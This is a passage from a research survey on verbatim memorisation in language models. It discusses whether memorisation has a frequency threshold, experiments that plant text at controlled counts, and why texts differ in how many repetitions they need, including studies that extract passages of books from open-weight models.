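| Log-linear | *a* + *bx* | 2 |
| Step | *a* below *x*\*, *a* + *h* from *x*\* upwards | 3 |
| Piecewise linear | *a* + *bx* + *c* · max(0, *x* − *x*\*) | 4 |
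| Logistic | *f* + (*g* − *f*) / (1 + (*n*₀/*n*)^*k*) | 4 |

Curves with more free parameters fit any given data more easily, so the comparison should use held-out items. One way is to divide the items into ten groups, fit each curve to nine and measure how well it predicts the tenth, then repeat this for each group. For yes-or-no results, a suitable measure is the average of −log *S* for items that the model reproduced and −log(1 − *S*) for the others, where *S* is the curve's prediction, kept slightly above 0 and below 1. Passages from the same document, and near-copies of each other, must go into the same group so that the test items are new.

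The step and the logistic are hard to distinguish when the tested frequencies are far apart. Suppose an experiment uses 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies. A step at 32 copies gives 0% at 16 and 100% at 64, while a logistic curve with its midpoint at 32 and a transition width of 2 gives about 1% and 99%. With 50 passages at each count, the results would typically differ by only about one passage, too little to distinguish the two shapes. Separating them would require closely spaced counts around the midpoint.

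A search for the best breakpoint will find one even in smooth data. To test for a real break, researchers can simulate many datasets from the fitted smooth curve, run the same search on each, and count how often it improves the fit by as much as it did on the real data. If this happens often, the improvement on the real data is not evidence of a break.

The breakpoint and the transition width should both have confidence intervals. A simple method is to resample the items with replacement, refit the curve, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the estimates for each quantity gives its interval. If *k* could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2, the width, 81^(1/*k*), could be anything from 9 to 6,561. A report of "a threshold at 100 copies" is meaningful only if both intervals are narrow.

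### Planting items at random counts

Planting items in the training data at random counts separates the effect of frequency from the effects of fame and simplicity. When Wei and colleagues did this during pretraining, they also removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted texts, so the counts were accurate. Memorisation also depended on when the texts appeared. Models given the texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, while models given them only in the last quarter memorised more than models given copies throughout the run. A planted experiment should therefore spread its copies evenly over training.

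Von Arx and Dieudonné spaced their counts more closely, which helps in locating a threshold. They used 12 counts between 1 and 128, with 2,810 book excerpts at each, and never more than doubled the count from one level to the next. They also balanced the groups by how well a model trained only on web text predicted the excerpts. Extraction from the left-to-right model rose logarithmically with the number of copies and then levelled off. In the model that learned to fill in the middle, it rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies. A proportional rise plotted on a logarithmic axis looks flat at first and then appears to climb sharply, so the same books at the same counts could suggest a threshold in one model and none in the other. The second model's copies were each split at different points, so 128 copies were not 128 identical exposures.

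Invented facts let researchers test whether a model recalls facts as well as wording. *FictionalQA* used news articles, blog posts and other documents about made-up events, with questions about each event. The researchers discarded questions that a strong model could answer without the documents. They fine-tuned open models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% web text, then tested whether the models could reproduce the last 50 tokens exactly and answer multiple-choice questions. When invented text made up 50% or more of the mixture, the models only memorised, with no visible period of generalisation.

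Scores also rose on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, though slightly less than on the other questions. Some of the gain therefore came from learning what such documents are like. Without the held-out events, that part of the gain would have looked like recall. *FictionalQA* is less useful for finding a frequency threshold, because the researchers did not assign counts at random. Smaller sets of documents were repeated more often, so the kind of text and the number of repetitions changed together.

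Yang and colleagues set an explicit rule for what counts as an exposure threshold. They planted rainfall records among 8,000 others, 1 to 32 times each, and continued training six existing models for ten passes, which gave 10 to 320 exposures. At each level they compared ten planted records with 400 controls that they never planted. A level passed if at least four of the ten improved more than 95% of the controls did, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. It also passed if the average improvement was significantly higher than the controls', after a correction for the number of levels and types of copy tested.

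For exact copies, the lowest number of exposures that passed was between 8 and 80, depending on the model, and one model showed no effect even at 320. The two tests often disagreed. One Chronos model passed the first test at 20 exposures and the second at 40. The TimesFM models passed the first at 10 but never passed the second.

This rule finds the lowest exposure at which an experiment of that size can detect an effect. If a fifth of the records at some level stand out from the controls, the chance that at least four of ten planted records do so is 12%. With 100 planted records and an equally strict rule, the chance of detecting the effect would be about 97%, and the reported threshold would fall even though the models were the same. The thresholds may also be lower than in pretraining, as Yang and colleagues note. Planted copies made up 19% of the training data, and no later training followed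 that could make the models forget them.

### An experiment that would decide between the views

No single study combines these precautions, but doing so would take only moderate effort. A team could invent passages and facts and plant about 200 of them at each of 20 repetition counts, from 1 to about 2,000, with each count roughly 1.5 times the last. Another 200 would be left out as controls. At 100 tokens per copy, the planted text would total about 130 million tokens, or 0.13% of a corpus of 100 billion. That is close to the 0.08% that Wei and colleagues planted without harming their models.

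The team would train models of at least two sizes, several times each. It would change how often each passage appears from run to run, so that the same passage appears 5 times in one run and 500 in another. Otherwise it could see only an average over many passages, not the curve for a single one. Half of the passages would have the same wording in every copy, and half would be reworded for each copy. The team would measure the log-probability per token, the probability of reproducing endings of 10 and 50 tokens near-verbatim, and the answers to questions.

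The experiment also needs to test whether the model still uses general patterns for an item it has memorised. Suppose an invented paper on image recognition unexpectedly appeared in a medical journal. As the model learns this, the probability of the medical journal must rise and that of every other venue must fall. The test should therefore measure the odds of a typical image-recognition conference against an unrelated venue, such as a law review. If the model still uses the general pattern, those odds should stay high, however often it has seen the reference.

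| View | Curve for a single item | Position of the midpoint | Effect of a larger model | Odds of the conference over the law review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definite threshold | A jump between neighbouring counts, on continuous scores too | The same count for most items and lengths of ending | Little or none | Collapse at the threshold |
| A smooth rise | Steady gains each time the count is multiplied | Moves with the length of ending | The curve shifts, with no jump | No prediction |
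| A threshold set by model size | A jump or a steep rise | The same share of the corpus for similar items | The midpoint falls | No prediction |
| Storage and generalisation coexist | Any shape | Any position | Any effect | Stay high at every count |

Some of these views are compatible, so a mixed result is quite possible. If individual items jumped at widely different counts, the claim of a definite threshold would hold for each item, but no single frequency would apply to all of them, and the claim of a smooth rise would hold only for the average. The repeated runs would show this directly, since each item would have its own curve. If the same item also jumped at different counts under different seeds, as with the models of Zhao and colleagues, even a single item would have no fixed threshold, only a probability of being memorised that changes with its count.

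## Why different texts and facts need different numbers of repetitions

A model may learn one fact or passage but not another that appears about as often in its training data. The model in *LMEnt* forgot some very common facts and learned some very rare ones. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that, across several families of models, memorised sequences tend to be more common than unmemorised ones, but the models also memorised some rare sequences and failed to memorise some common ones. The paper attributes this partly to chance. Other researchers have found more specific causes, which also help to explain why most frequency curves look smooth.

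### How sharp thresholds average into a smooth curve

Suppose a model's training data contains copies of three texts of equal length, and the model starts to reproduce a website's cookie notice at 4 copies, a paragraph of news at 40 and a string of random characters at 400.

| Copies of each text | Notice | News paragraph | Random string | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | no | no | no | 0% |
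| 4–39 | yes | no | no | 33% |
| 40–399 | yes | yes | no | 67% |
| 400 or more | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

Each text switches from not reproduced to reproduced with a single additional copy, but the share of texts reproduced rises from 0% to 100% over a 100-fold increase in copies. With 300 texts whose thresholds were spread evenly between 4 and 400 copies on a logarithmic axis, the steps in this share would be too small to see. The share would rise by 50 percentage points for each tenfold increase in copies, so the curve would be log-linear even though each text has a sharp threshold.

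In general, if text *i* has the threshold *nᵢ*\*, the share reproduced at *n* copies is

*S*(*n*) = (number of texts with *nᵢ*\* ≤ *n*) / (number of texts).

The curve for the group therefore shows how the thresholds are distributed. Carlini and colleagues found a straight line between 2 and 900 copies, which is what one would expect if their passages had sharp thresholds scattered evenly over that range, or if every passage improved gradually.

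Data on a group of texts can hardly show whether each text has a sharp threshold or a gradual one, because differences between the texts' thresholds widen the group's curve, just as counting errors do. If every text has a perfect step and the thresholds typically differ from the median by a factor of ten, the share of texts memorised rises from 10% to 90% over a 370-fold range of copies. If the thresholds vary just as much but every text has a transition width of 4, as in the fine-tuned models of Noor and colleagues, the range is about 430-fold.

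Halving every threshold moves the group's curve to the left without changing its width, while a change that helps some texts more than others also changes the width. If the cookie notice needed one copy instead of four, for example, the range in the table would grow from 100-fold to 400-fold. Parts of one item can also have different thresholds, as when GPT-4.1 gets a paper's title right at fewer citations than its venue. If the outcome for one text at a given count depends on something else, such as when the copies appeared, that text has its own gradual curve.

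### Text that a model can predict

Some texts need few copies because the model can work out most of the wording. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts a public list of passages that the Pythia models continue word for word for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. It classes a passage as recitation if the training data contains more than five copies. A passage with five or fewer copies counts as reconstruction if it follows a simple counting or repeating pattern, such as "181 182 183 184", since a model could complete it without having seen it. All other passages count as recollection.

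| Category | Model with 70 million parameters | Model with 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 | 1,416,014 |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 | 53,968 |
| Recollection | 18,468 | 210,314 |

The larger model has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, but the number of reconstructed passages less than doubled, so even the smallest model could complete many of these patterns. The number of recollected passages increased elevenfold. In the examples from ordinary prose, these were mostly legal and religious texts.

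Prashanth and colleagues drew the line at five copies to help predict which passages a model would memorise, not to set a general frequency threshold. They suspected that different features matter for rare and for common text. At each count they compared the perplexity of memorised and unmemorised passages, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model. The difference was largest at six copies and almost disappeared for heavily duplicated text, so they put the line at five. A predictor with separate settings for the three categories then did better on most measures than one that treated all passages alike. Lines at one copy and at ten did not generally do better than the line at five. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a follow-up that trains classifiers on similar categories, tries the line at 5, 50 and 1,000 copies.

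Prashanth and colleagues also concluded that above five copies, further repetition hardly raises the chance of memorisation. In later experiments with planted text, however, Wei and colleagues found that memorisation kept rising well beyond that count. The disagreement may come from the predictor Prashanth and colleagues used. One of its inputs was the trained model's perplexity on each passage, which repetition during training lowers, so perplexity already accounts for much of the effect of the count.

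Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, questioned whether the rarest passages are memorised at all. They drew a million sequences from the training data of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which reproduced about 9,000 of them. Of the reproduced sequences, 94% occurred at least once in every five million training examples, or about 20 times in the full corpus of about 98 million. The median reproduced sequence occurred close to 900 times.

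The 94% figure describes how common the reproduced sequences were, not the share of sequences with 20 copies that a model reproduces, so it is not a threshold. The counts are also rough, because Huang and colleagues searched a sample of ten million examples, in which 20 occurrences in the full corpus correspond to two, and looked for a 16-token piece of each sequence, which may also occur in other texts. Among sequences that occurred about 1,000 to 10,000 times, a 160-million-parameter model reproduced some and not others, so the count alone did not determine whether the model reproduced a sequence.

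Huang and colleagues then examined the remaining 6% by hand. Just over half were templates, such as computer code that repeats a name, in which the prompt already supplied the part that varies. Another 21% were variants of common texts, with different spacing, punctuation or wording, which an exact search misses. The rest were number series, repeated patterns, or combinations of familiar pieces, such as medical abbreviations followed by their full names. In these cases, a snapshot of the model taken before the sequence appeared could often produce it or something very close. The researchers call memorisation after a single occurrence an illusion.

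Researchers tested whether a model can memorise a sequence it has seen only once by inserting a new sequence into the training data and continuing training. With 128 sequences in each training batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could afterwards reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens of ordinary text, and about 5 tokens of text whose words had been shuffled. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, in which one sequence has even less influence.

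Ordinary text needs fewer repetitions because the model doesn't have to store all of it. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two copies of a model on almost the same data, but planted certain sequences in the data of only one. The copy that never saw the sequences still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other had memorised. If a passage of 32 tokens contains 8 that any good model would guess, the model has to learn only the other 24 through repetition.

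### Common pieces and complex strings

Pieces of a text can be common even when the whole text is not. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 20,000 artificial strings, each of which appeared once. The models reproduced strings made of common substrings earlier in training than strings made of rare ones. These models were small and of a different kind from GPT-4.1 or Pythia.

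Work on ordinary language models supports the same conclusion. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning sequences that started with nearly the same loss and improved by nearly the same amount after one training step. The sequences the models later memorised generally overlapped more with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one category of mathematical web pages, the median overlap was 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others. The Enron e-mails were an exception for one model. Counting only whole sequences misses this repetition of their parts, so a model may have had very different amounts of training on two sequences with equal counts.

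Unusual text may also be easier to memorise. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite Speicher and colleagues' finding that models begin to memorise strings earlier when the strings are more random. However, *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that large models memorise structurally complex sequences less often at moderate levels of duplication, and that small models show the reverse.

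Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Huang and colleagues found that the perplexity of shuffled sequences fell faster during training than that of ordinary ones, even though the models ended up reproducing less of the shuffled text. Random text starts with a higher perplexity than predictable text, so its perplexity has further to fall. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for the same strings in the same training run, the measured start of memorisation depends on whether the measure uses a fixed cut-off on recall or allows for what the model could predict anyway. The second kind of measure sets a separate cut-off for each string, so a predictable string must be recalled more reliably before it counts as memorised.

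Being able to predict a string from its context can even prevent a model from memorising it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite e-mails and planted a four-digit code in some of the target answers. When the original e-mail in the prompt also contained the code, the models learned to copy it, which did not require storing it. They could not recall the code once the researchers removed it from the prompt, even after many repetitions. When the code had never appeared in the prompt during training, a few repetitions could be enough for the models to memorise it.

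A model needs fewer repetitions to reproduce a predictable text but more to store it. The size of this effect varies between texts, which widens the curve for any mixed collection.

### When the copies appear

The effect of a copy also depends on when it appears in training. Huang and colleagues took snapshots of Pythia models after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps and continued training each one with planted sequences. After the same number of occurrences, the later snapshots could reproduce longer stretches of these sequences. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers tested the models during this continued training. The later snapshots were better language models and had less left to learn about each sequence.

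In a full training run, the model also has less time to forget copies that appear late. Suppose each exposure adds one unit to a memory trace and half of the trace fades every 10,000 steps. Ten copies at the end of training leave ten units. Ten copies placed together 50,000 steps earlier leave only 10/32, or about 0.3, so it would take 320 early copies to match ten late ones. Real forgetting is less regular, but Wei and colleagues saw an effect in the same direction when they planted texts in the first or last quarter of training. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that codes planted very late with few copies could leave a stronger trace than codes planted earlier with far more copies.

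The interval between copies also matters. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) proposes that each exposure is followed by a "memorization window" during which the model still retains what it learned, so another copy adds little, while a copy that arrives after the window reinforces what the model has begun to forget. The paper defines memorisation by its function in learning, not by whether text can be extracted, so the length of this window may not apply to verbatim recall.

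If every copy of a passage came at the end of training, the model would memorise it after fewer repetitions. In a natural corpus, copies appear at irregular points, so a model may see two passages ten times each but at quite different stages of training. The chance of memorisation therefore rises gradually with the number of copies, even if a fixed schedule of copies would have produced a sharp threshold.

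Other items in the training data can also change the result. In one experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues ranked each planted code among all 10,000 possible four-digit codes by the probability that the model gave it, and scored it as

log₂ 10,000 − log₂(rank).

A code ranked first scores 13.3 and a code ranked 5,000th scores 1. In one experiment, the training data contained codes with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 copies. Codes with two copies scored well above chance, and the model could reproduce many of those with four. In a second experiment, every planted code had two copies, and the scores fell to chance. Both experiments used the same type of model, but a researcher would have reported a threshold at or below two copies in the first and above two in the second.

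One possible reason is that the more frequent codes taught the model the general task of linking a person to a code, which made the rare codes easier to learn. The experiment can't show whether this is the reason, because the mixed data also contained more planted examples in total.

### Passages that disappear and return

A model may have stored a passage that it fails to reproduce when tested. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tracked passages that a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and the seven-billion-parameter Amber model had processed only once, early in training. They chose complex passages, which a standard compression program could shorten by less than 20%. At regular intervals they prompted each model with 32 tokens of a passage and counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn its next 64 tokens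 into the original.

Most passages were never memorised. For the others, the number of errors rose and fell between snapshots with no overall trend, so the models recovered passages about as often as they lost them. Some passages needed more than 50 corrections at one snapshot and fewer than 10 at a later one, although the model had not been trained on them again.

Duan and colleagues suspected that these passages had been in the weights all along. They made 200 altered copies of the earlier snapshot, each time adding a little random noise to every weight. For the passages that would later return, the best copy came about as close to the original text as the later snapshot did. The same procedure failed on passages that the models never memorised or had not yet seen. Generating 200 continuations from the unaltered model also failed, so extra attempts alone do not explain the recovery. The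 hidden passages had an unusually low loss, which lets researchers find them with less computation.

This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that a model learns very little from one occurrence. However, some of the passages may have had undetected near-copies in the training data, which could explain part of the effect. The researchers excluded only passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example. The examples that Duan and colleagues print include a blog's disclaimer and an automatic message from a chat channel for Ubuntu users, both the sort of text that recurs with small changes. The noise experiment is still good evidence that a model can store a passage that it does not currently reproduce.

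A model can store a passage after fewer repetitions than it takes for a test to detect it. Test results also fluctuate between snapshots of the model, which widens the frequency curve for each passage. Averaging over several snapshots would show how large this effect is.

### The text around the prompt

The number of copies a passage seems to need also depends on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues showed that longer prompts reveal more memorised text, and Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that the number of passages reproduced in full grew almost exponentially with prompt length. They also found that models of different sizes mostly memorise the same passages, so the differences between passages are not just due to chance in one training run.

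Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested how the text before a prompt affects the extraction of memorised passages. They gave three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the openings of 50,000 web passages, presenting each one alone, after a document on a related subject, and after an unrelated document. They counted a passage as extractable if the model gave the passage's next 32 tokens a joint probability above e^(−16), or about one in nine million.

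Most extractable passages stayed extractable in all three conditions, especially with long prompts. Fewer changed status, and nearly all of those had been close to the cut-off. Added text made some passages extractable, but more often it stopped a passage from being extractable. Llama 3 had 318 passages that were extractable in at least one condition with a 32-token prompt, and 858 with a 128-token prompt.

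Satvaty and colleagues did not count copies, but their results suggest how prompts would affect a frequency curve. A longer prompt would shift the curve towards lower counts. Variation in the surrounding text would mainly blur the curve near the threshold, where a small change in probability decides the outcome.

Prompts can also matter more for some training methods than for others. In the model that von Arx and Dieudonné trained to fill in missing text, replacing the true beginning of a passage with an unrelated one almost eliminated recall, while replacing the true ending reduced it much less. The number of copies needed for recall therefore depends on whether the test prompt includes the cue that the model learned to associate with the passage.

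### Differences between books

The largest differences between individual texts are found among books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. They gave the model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability of the next 50, then moved forward ten characters and repeated the test through the whole book. They then worked out how much of the book lay within passages whose probability was above a chosen level. The table shows the results for two novels at a level of 1%.

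| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on Books3. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen sequences from the dataset, but it had memorised virtually all of *1984*, so the average doesn't show how much memorisation varies between books.

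Models of similar size also differed on the same book. Using a lower cut-off of 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B had memorised 4% and Qwen 2.5 72B 6%. Prompt length had a large effect here too, with Llama 3.1's memorised share of *Beloved* rising from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800.

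Much of the difference between books must come from frequency. Popular novels exist in many copies and people quote them all over the web, so Books3 is only one place where they might appear in training data. Cooper and colleagues had no counts for individual books, so they cannot say how many copies *Harry Potter* needed or whether *Sandman Slim* would have been memorised to the same extent with as many. The developers' choices of data and training method are also partly unknown, so the differences between model families have several possible explanations.

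Comparisons within one book are more informative, because each complete copy contains every passage once. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but not a stretch of about 45,000 characters in the first half, even with 800 tokens of context. Complete copies cannot explain that gap, but quotations elsewhere may explain some of it, as they do for the famous lines of *Beloved*, which models from several companies reproduce. The rest could come from how predictable the passages are or from when the copies appeared in training. Nobody outside Meta can tell which without the training data.
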